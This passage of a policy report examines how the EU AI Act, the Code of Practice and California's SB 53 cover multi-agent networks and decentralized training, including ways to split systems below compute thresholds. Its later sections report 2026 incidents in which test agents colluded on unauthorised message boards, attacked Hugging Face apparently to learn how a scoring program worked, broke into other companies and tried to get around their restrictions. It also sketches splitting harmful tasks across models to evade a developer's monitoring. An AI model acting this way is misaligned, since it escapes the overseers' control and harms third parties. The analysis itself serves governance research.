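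A provider covered by the Act may still be unable to comply with it. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace, for example as it accumulates memories. They advise providers to start with a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The bank could compile this inventory for its own four agents, but not for an open network, because it doesn't know in advance which agents Agent A will hire.

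*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) finds that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, but many tasks people give agents have no correct answer. It also requires a way to stop the system, but an agent may already have sent an irreversible payment. Developers of systemic-risk models must address deliberate misuse, while providers of agents have only general cybersecurity duties.

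Their longer paper with Kolt focuses on agents that are high-risk and also run on a model with systemic risk. The Act imposes the most duties on these agents, so gaps there are fairly strong evidence that the rules fit agents poorly. The paper's analysis doesn't cover systems that have no high-risk purpose and are built from models below the systemic-risk threshold, and the Act imposes far fewer duties on those systems.

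Hacker and Holweg use the most ambitious language, calling for "a fundamental shift in oversight toward the orchestration layer". They consider a new category of "GPAI agent" for agents that many businesses build on, with duties like those for general-purpose models. Assessing such an agent once would be more efficient than leaving every customer to assess it. The category could also cover agents that run on sub-threshold models, where Hacker and Holweg expect the regulatory gap to widen as those models improve.

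Yet they conclude that there is "no major urgency" for such a reform. Their main reason is that most of the risk comes from the underlying model, whose developer already has to foresee and reduce it, so rules for agents would duplicate the work. They also mention the cost to small companies and the protection that cybersecurity and liability laws offer. The duplication argument is reasonable for an agent built on a systemic-risk model, but it fails for the sub-threshold models they had just discussed, whose developers have no duty to assess systemic risk. Their proposals for the AI Act are also narrower than the shift they call for: fixed schedules for human oversight of high-risk agents, the clarification of Article 25 for medical and similar uses, and the wider duty to cooperate.

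Nugteren instead sees the main gap in interactions between agents from different providers. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to analyse reasonably foreseeable risks, and Article 72(2) requires them to analyse a system's interactions with other AI systems once it is on the market. But each provider sees only its own side of an exchange. It can't test its agent against every agent it might encounter, and the Act has no mechanism for providers to share what they find. Draft guidelines would count linked components as one system, but this helps only when the components serve a single high-risk purpose.

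Stock markets have already had a failure of this kind. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, one large sell order set off a chain reaction among automated trading programs that briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value. No individual program malfunctioned, as Nugteren notes, so testing each one alone might have found nothing wrong.

None of these writers denies that a single agent is an AI system. Nannini and colleagues are right that the definitions are broad enough to cover one, and they also cover a group of agents that one company runs as a product. An open network fits the Act less easily because it has no boundary. When Agent A pays a stranger's agent for a search, the bank might be using that agent "under its authority", as the definition of a deployer requires, or it might just be buying a service. The stranger has duties for its own agent, and may have them even if it is outside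 the Union. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an annotated text of the Act, shows that Article 2 covers providers in other countries that place AI systems on the Union market. But no provider placed the network itself on the market, so none has duties for the network as a whole.

The following table compares the three forms under the AI Act alone. It applies when every model was trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP and the Commission has not designated any of them as having systemic risk.

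| Form | Duties without a high-risk purpose | Duties with a high-risk purpose | Risk that nobody must assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-operator system | Model developers: documentation. Bank: transparency where it applies | Bank, as provider and deployer: risk management, logging and human oversight for the whole system | Dangerous abilities of the combination, if it has no high-risk purpose |
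| Contracted chain | Model developers: documentation. Bank and suppliers: transparency, each for its own system | Bank: the same as above. Suppliers whose systems the bank has repurposed: cooperation, unless they ruled out high-risk use | The same. With a high-risk purpose, the bank must assess the whole but may lack information about the models |
| Open network | Model developers: documentation. Each provider: transparency for its own agent | Bank: its own system and that system's interactions. Other providers: their own agents, if those are high-risk | Harm that arises from the network as a whole, even if each provider has assessed its own agent |

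## Training and running models on decentralized networks

Compute thresholds are easiest to enforce when one developer trains a model in one data centre. But a group can now train one large model on machines in many places, and independent owners can run finished models on their own machines for anyone who sends a request. Training compute counts towards a threshold wherever the chips are, so spreading a run over twenty sites does not take the model below the threshold, though it may make the run harder to notice and the responsible party harder to identify. Running finished models uses inference compute, which the thresholds leave out, so a network that serves hundreds of small models may not trigger any of them.

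Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two kinds of training run that people often confuse in policy debates. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates chips at several sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, and the law can handle such a run because OpenAI is clearly the developer. Developers usually spread training across sites to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites, though it predicts that developers will build bigger single sites first. In decentralized training, a community supplies the chips and no central body coordinates the work. Kryś and colleagues found no fully decentralized training protocol in 2025, and the two large open runs published since then also depended on an identifiable company.

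### How distant machines train one model

In ordinary training, many copies of a model each process different data, and after every step they exchange the adjustments they calculated. This exchange is quick inside a data centre but far too slow over a home internet connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that, at a typical upload speed, each exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

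Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, made the exchanges much rarer. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ, and trains its own copy on its own data for many steps, which gives it slightly different parameters, θ_r. It then sends the others only the difference, Δ_r = θ − θ_r. With R sites, the shared model for the next round is

θ_new = θ − α × (Δ_1 + … + Δ_R) / R

where α sets the size of the update. If α is 1, the new model is simply the average of the copies. (DiLoCo also carries over part of the previous updates, which smooths the process.) With eight sites, Douillard and colleagues matched the results of ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

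Later experiments had less favourable results. The copies drift apart between exchanges, and their average is slightly worse than a single model trained synchronously. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5, and a naive extrapolation to 10,000 sites suggests a factor of six.

Developers can also compress what the sites send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the same name, trained over the internet with a method that sends only the largest changes, in shortened form, and saves the rest for later rounds. The sites computed for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results.

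DiLoCo requires every site to hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agora* how Pluralis Research instead divided its model into seven stages and gave each machine only one. This allowed consumer graphics cards to take part, and no participant had the complete model.

### The public runs so far

The compute figures below come from the formula 6 × P × D.

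| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Participants | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | Up to 14 machines at once, by approval | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | By approval | 2.9% | 0.29% |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70, up to 20 at once, open to anyone | 4.8% | 0.48% |
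| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research, 2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines, open to anyone | 0.26% | 0.026% |

The largest of these runs used about a twentieth of the compute that would trigger the EU's presumption of systemic risk. Training DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download, took about seven times as much compute as that run. But Consilience and Covenant-72B are both above the Commission's indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models, so who their provider is already matters somewhat in practice.

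Covenant-72B is a respectable model for its compute. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had nearly twice as many training tokens. But Llama 2 came out in 2023, and it still did better on several other tests. Consilience scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, about what guessing would achieve with four options per question. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presents that run mainly as proof that training over the internet works at this scale. (Psyche is the company's training network.)

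Decentralized networks may be better suited to post-training. In reinforcement learning, much of the work is generating answers, which machines can do separately, even with an out-of-date copy of the model. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used over 800 machines to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that the company trained that model twice, once in the usual way and once on 24 Psyche nodes. A group can therefore start from a strong open-weight model and skip the most expensive stage. Under the EU's one-third rule, the group would often not become the provider of the modified model.

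Prime Intellect went back to a central cluster for its next model. *INTELLECT-3* describes this 106-billion-parameter model, which the company built by post-training another developer's base model on 512 Nvidia chips. Efficiency is one reason to prefer a central cluster. The Pluralis run processed only 63 per cent as many tokens per unit of available compute as a central cluster would have.

### How fast the runs could grow

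Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest decentralized training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. At the end of 2025, the largest decentralized runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than the largest centralized ones. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI thinks developers are unlikely to find enough chips for that this decade.

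Decentralized training is much closer to the legal thresholds than to the frontier. If its compute kept growing 20-fold a year, a successor to Covenant-72B would pass 10^25 FLOP in about a year, in spring 2027, and 10^26 about nine months later. That pace looks doubtful, since Covenant-72B used less than twice as much compute as Consilience, and the Pluralis run that followed was far smaller. Still, volunteers have assembled enough hardware before for a run above the EU threshold. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power to perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. Paying contributors in tokens might attract far more hardware than relying on volunteers. The machines that secure Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that the same money spent on an AI data centre would allow a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

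### Running models on other people's machines

Suppose the bank's Agent C, which reads company filings, runs on a network of independent machines. Its model has 50 billion parameters and takes up about 100 gigabytes, so one machine with two data-centre chips can hold all of it. A directory sends each request to an available machine. That machine's owner has the weights and can normally read the request, including anything confidential in it. An authority can order that owner to stop, but the directory will send later requests to other machines.

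A larger model can run in parts, with each machine holding a few layers and passing its intermediate results to the next. Prime Intellect has used this arrangement to generate synthetic data. The machine that handles the first layers can read the request, but those in the middle receive only the intermediate results, which are lists of numbers that may still reveal something about the text. No owner needs to have the full weights. An order against one owner removes only that owner's copy of one part, and the network can keep running as long as another machine holds the same part.

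*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes training and running models so that nobody ever assembles the complete weights. Avraham and colleagues like the idea because it would keep a model's value with the people who contributed to it. It would help safety by preventing anyone from stealing the model, or downloading it and removing its safeguards. But evaluators could not get a copy to test, and would have to examine the model through the network, with the cooperation of its participants.

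Once a model's weights are openly released, nobody can recall it. Kryś and colleagues point out that authorities still have some leverage, because running a large model for many users takes specialised chips, which are mostly in large clusters with known operators. Decentralized inference would weaken that leverage. Kryś and colleagues reported that work on it was under way in 2025, and Nous Research's *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* lists it as the second phase of the company's network.

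### Who is the provider?

Under the AI Act, a model's provider is the party that places it on the market under its name. The participants who trained Covenant-72B needed nobody's approval and appeared only as identifiers on a blockchain called Bittensor. A validating program tested whether each contribution reduced the model's errors, chose up to 20 contributions for each round, and determined who earned rewards. But Covenant AI's team designed the model, selected the data, changed the training settings when progress stalled, fine-tuned the result outside the network and published it. On an ordinary reading, Covenant AI is the provider, and the participants are closer to suppliers of computing power. If Covenant AI places the model on the EU market, it needs at least a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

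The Pluralis run also had a gatekeeper, a program that checked each machine's software and assigned the machine to a stage. Pluralis hosted the services that saved and monitored the model. An authority could have ordered the company to stop admitting machines. However, the code is public, and Avraham and colleagues say that the gatekeeper is a convenience and that the training programs are sufficient without it.

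Suppose that anonymous programmers publish such code, holders of a token vote on the design, and a blockchain pays contributors automatically. If 200 contributors each supply 10^24 operations, the run uses 2 × 10^26, twice California's threshold, but each contributor has used only 1 per cent of the threshold. A court might decide that whoever organised the run had used the whole amount. New York's law fits the case better because it can treat a group "acting in concert" as one developer, but the state would first have to find out who the members were.

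Regulators may find it most practical to target a business that sells access to the finished model, because it has customers and bank accounts. But that business probably took no part in the training and could not supply information about it. It also would not have a model provider's duties if it had only built a product on the model.

Some networks may also be less decentralized than they appear. Covenant AI later left Bittensor, and its founder, Sam Dare, accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of "decentralisation theatre". BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reports his claims that Steeves had far more control than the public believed and that Covenant's projects had lost their token payments. Nobody had independently confirmed these claims. If they are true, at least one person could discipline participants by withholding money, and a court could order that person to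 act. A regulator faced with a supposedly leaderless network should find out who can change the code and who controls the payments.

### Risks and countermeasures

Kryś and colleagues raise four concerns about governance. More people could obtain capable models, especially if today's open-weight developers stopped publishing theirs. Authorities could lose the ability to shut a model down, because a peer-to-peer network has no central point of control. A developer could divide a training run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a small job. Large runs would also become harder to detect, because the sites would be small and would seldom communicate.

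They also see benefits in collectively owned models, which could reduce the power of a few large companies and let hospitals or other holders of private data contribute to training without handing the data over. They don't conclude that decentralization is bad on balance, and suggest governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and defences improve. The largest companies can adopt any better training method themselves and will still have far more chips.

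A rule on AI compute can be useful without catching everyone, and for now the chips that matter most come from very few factories. A more pessimistic view, which Ansari attributes to a critic named Mueller, therefore overstates the problem. On that view, AI compute is just distributed computing, so governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from simulations that a determined and well-funded developer could exceed existing compute thresholds using many small sites, at greater cost than in one data centre, though the simulations extrapolate well beyond any published run. He therefore wants governments to register clusters of chips as well as training runs. Executive Order 14110 had required companies to report very large clusters, but it defined them by speed rather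 than memory, which limits the size of the model a site can hold. Rahman would require registration of any cluster that exceeds 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in speed or memory (1,280 gigabytes). He estimates that the memory limit would raise the cost of a hidden 10^25 run by about half. It would also force the developer to use more sites, any of which might reveal the operation.

Under this rule, every participant in Covenant AI's public run would have had to register. Covenant AI expected each to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which by Rahman's figures for that generation equal about 18 H100s in speed and have roughly 1,500 gigabytes of memory. Most contributors to Pluralis's public run used consumer graphics cards and would have been far below the registration threshold.

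A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip and where it is. Newer chips could also confirm their location by answering coded messages from servers at known places. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. Most chips already in use lack the features this requires, and manufacturers often cannot add them later. Protection and rewards for whistleblowers need no new hardware. Rahman expects them to work well against dispersed operations, which need staff at many sites, but less well against a foreign government. He considers limiting internet speeds and monitoring internet traffic unpromising.

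*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Most include a registry of chip locations, and five include protection for whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that it will remain feasible to track new chips because production is concentrated. As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, they expect efforts to find hidden chips that somebody already owns to fail first. Satellites can reliably spot a facility with about 10,000 H100s, but not one that fills a few racks. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, researchers have traced 15.7 million to a company, and hundreds of thousands or more have no known owner.

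Registration would limit inference much less than training. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so a site below Rahman's memory limit could still run one. A network of smaller models would need even less memory at each site. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or more chips can run on a few. Once a dangerous model exists, containing it would require monitoring even small clusters, which he considers much harder than restricting training.

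## Whether oversight of frontier models already covers agent networks

Hacker and Holweg see little urgency in new rules for agents because the developers of the underlying models already have to foresee and reduce most of the risk. If nearly every agent runs on a model from one of a few large developers, the same reasoning could apply to networks of agents. The developers' duties might then protect the public even though no one is required to assess how agents behave in combination.

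### The case that the gap is small

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documents 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. Nearly all of them relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. According to *Further Details*, a page on the project's website, only these three companies and Chinese developers ran their own models. The others built scaffolds and orchestrating programs on other companies' models.

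A regulator that supervised three companies would therefore oversee the models inside most popular agents. The best models from all three companies are almost certainly in the EU's systemic-risk tier.

These developers can also see how customers use their models. Suppose the investment bank's four agents all run on one frontier model, which the bank rents through the developer's interface. At each step, an agent's scaffold sends the developer's servers the agent's instructions, messages from the other agents and tool results. Unless its contract with the bank forbids this, the developer could piece together the whole group's work from these requests. If the agents were attacking another company's computers, the developer could close the bank's account within minutes, long before an authority had found the bank and issued an order.

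The developers' duties also continue after release. The European Commission told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that they apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". If somebody invents a much better scaffold a year after a model's release, the developer should reassess the model.

The figures on concentration are good evidence for popular, general-purpose agents, but they leave out much of what matters here. Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and kept only public, general-purpose products that need little configuration. An agent also needed a large following or an important developer, such as one worth at least $1 billion. These criteria exclude specialised agents, systems that companies build for internal use, and the software kits that programmers use to build their own agents. Small models are probably most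 common in these excluded categories, and Nugteren is worried about narrow agents of this kind.

The index also counts products rather than use, and a product that uses the GPT or Gemini family may run on one of that family's small, cheap models. Five of the 30 agents come from Chinese companies, and several of the best Chinese models at the time were below the 10^25 threshold. As models below the threshold improve, businesses will have less reason to pay for frontier models.

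### What the Code of Practice requires

The AI Act describes the duties for systemic-risk models in a few lines. The Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, independent experts whom the Commission appointed, explains them in detail. The Code is voluntary, and following it does not prove that a developer complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code.

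The chapter applies to providers of models, not of AI systems, but its recitals say risk assessment should include the reasonably foreseeable system around the model, including other software and the computing power available when it runs. Signatories identify the risks from a model, test it, decide whether the risks are acceptable and add safeguards if they are not. They must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. To identify other risks, they work through a list of possible sources, several of which concern agents.

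| Subject | What signatories undertake | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Consider the model's ability to use tools and the tools it can reach, including other AI models | Covers only the signatory's own model |
| Scaffolds | Test with scaffolds and tools that match the expected use and the skills of likely attackers | Other companies' existing products count only if the signatory knows of them |
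| Interaction with other AI systems | Consider it as a possible source of systemic risk | No specified test |
| Collusion | Consider the model's tendency to collude, coordinate badly or come into conflict with other AI | No specified test |
| Changes after release | Update the risk report if tools, inference compute or use in AI systems change materially | The signatory has to find out about the change |
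| Monitoring | Monitor the model inside the signatory's own AI systems, and gather information about its use elsewhere | Looser methods elsewhere, such as user feedback and public forums |

The rule on scaffolds is probably the most useful of these for agents. A signatory that tested a model only in a bare harness, when its own customers had a much better one, would break its commitment. The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for improvements after the test and for abilities the test may have missed. This is close to the buffer Davidson and colleagues proposed.

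The margin and the updates may still not keep up with new systems. A developer that deliberately changes its model must reassess it before releasing the change. When outsiders build something new, the developer only has to update its report within a "reasonable" time after learning of it. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. Johan Land put together the final version of his puzzle solver, which uses models from three companies, in less than a month.

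The provisions on collusion are weaker. Collusion is on the list of possible sources of risk, so signatories have to consider it, but it isn't one of the four risks they must always examine. It could still matter if it might lead to one of those four, such as loss of control. Nugteren counts "techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents" among the safeguards that the Code requires, but the Code lists these techniques, which include identifiers for models and special communication protocols, only as examples of safeguards a signatory might choose.

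The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which the Code repeats, sets a deeper limit. It covers only risks specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Eight small models might together be able to find and exploit software flaws, even though none of them is near the frontier. On a strict reading, that danger is not a systemic risk, because it doesn't come from the advanced capabilities of any one model.

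The experts who led the drafting want the Commission to interpret the definition strictly. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They ask the Commission to clarify that the duties concern only risks specific to the frontier, and to consider thresholds based on capabilities or other factors besides compute. The request makes sense because such a demanding code would overwhelm a small company. But narrowing the frontier rules makes them less suitable as a safeguard against groups of weaker models.

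### California's law and the companies' own frameworks

SB 53 has no comparable list of agent-related risks, and it lets developers choose most of the methods in their risk frameworks. It does require summaries of risks from internal use, which could still matter for agents because a developer may run thousands of agents before it sells any.

A company can use the same framework in California and the EU. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework that marks which passages come from the Code and which from SB 53. Under the Code, a framework must normally define tiers of risk by a model's capabilities, with stronger safeguards at each higher tier. The company may also use other measures, such as the model's tendencies. The Code neither prevents nor requires a tier for what a company's model can do together with other companies' models.

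There is little public evidence about agent evaluations. Of the 13 agents in the index with the highest levels of autonomy, developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from the three large developers, which supports the view that these companies do more than the rest. But 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no public information about third-party tests. Some developers may have run tests without publishing them. Staufer and colleagues used only public information and correspondence, and fewer than a quarter of the companies responded.

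Existing evaluations also cover the wrong layer for a network. A developer tests its own agent product, but a company that builds a different agent on the same model often publishes no evaluation of it. The AI Agent Index website concludes that no single entity bears clear responsibility, because model developers, agent builders and deployers are all involved.

### What one developer can see

The bank's four agents were easy to oversee when they all ran on one developer's model. Suppose instead that only Agent A runs on that model, Agents B and C run on open-weight models on the bank's own machines, and a supplier runs Agent D on another company's model. The developer of Agent A's model sees what Agent A receives and writes, so it learns what the bank told Agent C to do, or what Agent D's programs did afterwards, only if somebody passes that information to Agent A.

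A criminal could exploit this division by sending the frontier model only the parts of a task that are difficult but look harmless, and giving the rest to a model without safeguards. The developer would see ordinary requests. If it became suspicious and closed the account, the criminal could connect a different model to the same scaffold.

Testing one model more carefully would not solve this problem. In the experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, testing Claude alone could not have shown how often it would produce vulnerable software together with Llama 2, because the result depended on both models. Llama 2 is also open-weight, so its developer would not have seen the requests.

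Anthropic could have tested Claude together with Llama 2, but a developer can't try every partner. With n models, there are

n × (n − 1) / 2

possible pairs. A hundred models give 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, before anybody varies the tools, the instructions or the orchestrating program. Nugteren does not propose to test them all. She would have developers test general situations, such as conflicting instructions, competition, and coordination with systems that pursue other goals. They would document what they found and say plainly where they had done no such tests. The companies that assemble and use the agents would be mainly responsible for testing the actual combination, because they can see it. This is a reasonable division of labour, but it gives the main task to companies that have no duty to carry it out unless their system has a high-risk purpose.

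When a bank or a criminal runs a downloaded open-weight model, the developer receives no requests and has no account to close. The Code suggests monitoring such use in other ways, including watching software repositories, known malware and public forums. These methods may reveal a widespread pattern but will rarely reveal a single private system. Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so a good deal of capability is already beyond any developer's control.

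Investigators may have trouble assigning responsibility for an accident even when they have all the records. Nugteren cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which, for 53.5 per cent of failures, the best automated method identified the agent responsible. It identified the exact step for only 14.2 per cent. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the records and remained uncertain about many of them. In a mixed chain, each company has only part of the records, and the AI Office and national authorities divide supervision, so neither may receive the full account.

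### The attack on Hugging Face

One test of how well a developer can oversee a network of its own agents came in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking skills with about 1,200 agents that it had intended to keep isolated. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from an independent investigation that METR published on 26 August. METR concluded that the attack seemed intended mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

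The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that agents in its own test had probably been responsible, according to the technical report it published in August.

This should have been an easy case for oversight. OpenAI had trained the models, built the test, run every agent and paid for the computers, so it didn't need another company's permission to read the messages or stop the agents. The models were at the frontier, so the strictest rules were the relevant ones, and the Code specifically mentions cyberattacks, collusion and interaction with other AI systems. If OpenAI could still miss an attack by hundreds of agents, the developer of one model in a mixed chain is unlikely to do better.

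The incident is weaker evidence of a gap in the law. The Code already contained duties that applied to this kind of danger, and another rule about agent networks might not have made anyone look at the message board sooner. Having one company run everything probably also helped METR count the agents and messages afterwards, because the records it needed were presumably all in one place. In an open network, each owner would have had a small part of them.

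It also supports the argument about testing models separately. About 500 of the agents did not join the attack, so an evaluator watching only one of them might have seen nothing alarming. The agents averaged about 58 messages each, and the total was remarkable mainly because so many agents were writing to the same board.

The Code requires an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days after a signatory learns that its model was involved. For OpenAI, this period would have ended around 25 July. On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each briefed them before going public. Anthropic had just disclosed three break-ins by its own models. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes one official saying that the Commission might "follow up more formally". The officials described bilateral contacts,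 so their account doesn't make clear whether OpenAI had also filed the formal report by then.

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the AI Act made the Hugging Face incident reportable but may not do so for future incidents. California's 15-day rule may not have applied, because SB 53 mostly limits critical safety incidents to those that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and there are no reports that the attack caused any of these.

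Other incidents followed a similar pattern. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, Anthropic found its three break-ins when it reviewed more than 140,000 evaluation runs, apparently in response to the news from OpenAI. Google announced in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a security test.

Outsiders discovered the largest known network of this kind. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a noticeboard. They stored results there, exchanged links and left hints for later agents. Some tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit weaknesses in the site. According to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), four security researchers counted 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages and attributed them to 3,103 agents. Each agent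 made fewer than five edits on average, which would be easy to overlook when reviewing a single agent. All the agents apparently came from one company, although they used a third party's site, as agents in an open network might.

### The AI Office since August 2026

At the time of the attack on Hugging Face, the AI Office could not yet enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Its powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Providers of models released before August 2025 have another year to bring them into compliance.

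The Office began by sending formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, the Commission confirmed on 1 September. Soares reports that the requests covered protection against security threats, access for independent testers, and monitoring after release. The Commission separately contacted providers that had not published summaries of their training data. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, called the requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

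On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about its agents' use of DseWiki, though a spokesman would not say when. The Commission had no such report about an incident in May, when OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act requires reports of "serious incidents" but does not make entirely clear how serious they must be. OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office about RubyGems, so the dispute is about the formal report, not whether the Office knew.

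In mid-September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. When journalists asked about his proposal, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. That week the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she would bring the leading AI companies together to discuss the pace of development.

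The spokesperson's claim is plausible for a frontier model on the European market. The AI Office can evaluate such a model, require its provider to reduce the risks, and have it withdrawn. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, agrees that these powers are sufficient but says the Office needs more political support, money and technical expertise.

It is less clear whether the Act covers a model still in testing. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. He describes the Act as product legislation, which focuses on when a company places something on the market. According to Hardwareluxx, summarising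 a Euronews report, legal experts think the Act does not apply to the testing incidents, but a Commission official thinks it can apply if a model escapes a test and affects the EU market.

Both positions have some merit. The exemption protects work such as experiments that stay in the laboratory. The reason for it largely disappears once a model breaks into a real company's computers, even if the developer never intended a real-world test. The Commission's position also fits its statement that the duties begin with pre-training, but a court may give more weight to the exemption's wording. The Code avoids part of the difficulty because its signatories have agreed to assess risks during development as well as after release, but it cannot give the AI Office powers that the Act does not.

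Withdrawal from the market may also do little about an accident that happened during a test. Harshvardhan Pandit, of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a provider can say it has shut down the model and now uses a different one. He would prefer regulators to spell out which precautions they can require, such as cutting off internet access until a developer has solved a safety problem.

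The AI Office took a further step in October, first reported on 14 October in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Three days later, *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) described the action as an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other companies. According to Hardwareluxx, the Commission had found the information the companies volunteered insufficient and demanded much more. It was not publicly known whether the Commission had made simple requests for this information or adopted formal decisions requiring it. By then, the Commission had not found a breach of the Act or imposed a penalty.

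Even if the Commission wins the argument about testing, its enforcement powers over models will still apply to one model and one provider at a time. Its information requests reportedly cover each provider's own security, evaluations and monitoring, but not what happens when one provider's agents work with another's.

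## Rules against splitting a system to stay below a threshold

Since the frontier rules apply to one model at a time, a company can stay outside them by using several smaller models instead of one large one. Any numerical threshold gives companies a reason to split a system, and the usual legal answer is to add the pieces together. An aggregation rule has to specify what it adds (users, money, training compute) and what link makes separate pieces count as one, such as a common owner, a common purpose, or sale as a single product. Lawmakers also have to decide whether an authority must prove that somebody split the product on purpose.

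For AI, that proof would be hard to get. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) quotes the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who objects that a compute threshold gives developers a reason to keep their models below it, but not necessarily to make them less dangerous. But a smaller model is also cheaper to train and run, so a developer that wanted to avoid the rules and one that wanted to save money could build the same model and leave much the same records.

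### The Commission's draft rule on complex systems

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, contain the nearest rule for AI. Several AI systems may form part of a more complex one and together, through a shared purpose or through what they produce, have a material influence on a decision about an individual. The draft then counts them as one system when deciding whether it is high-risk. To prevent circumvention, "split architectures are assessed as a whole". The rule also covers "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions" if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

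The components are linked here by what they do together. They need not have the same owner, and an authority need not show that anyone split the system to avoid duties. But if an authority later finds that a provider misclassified a system to circumvent the high-risk rules, it can impose penalties as well as require compliance.

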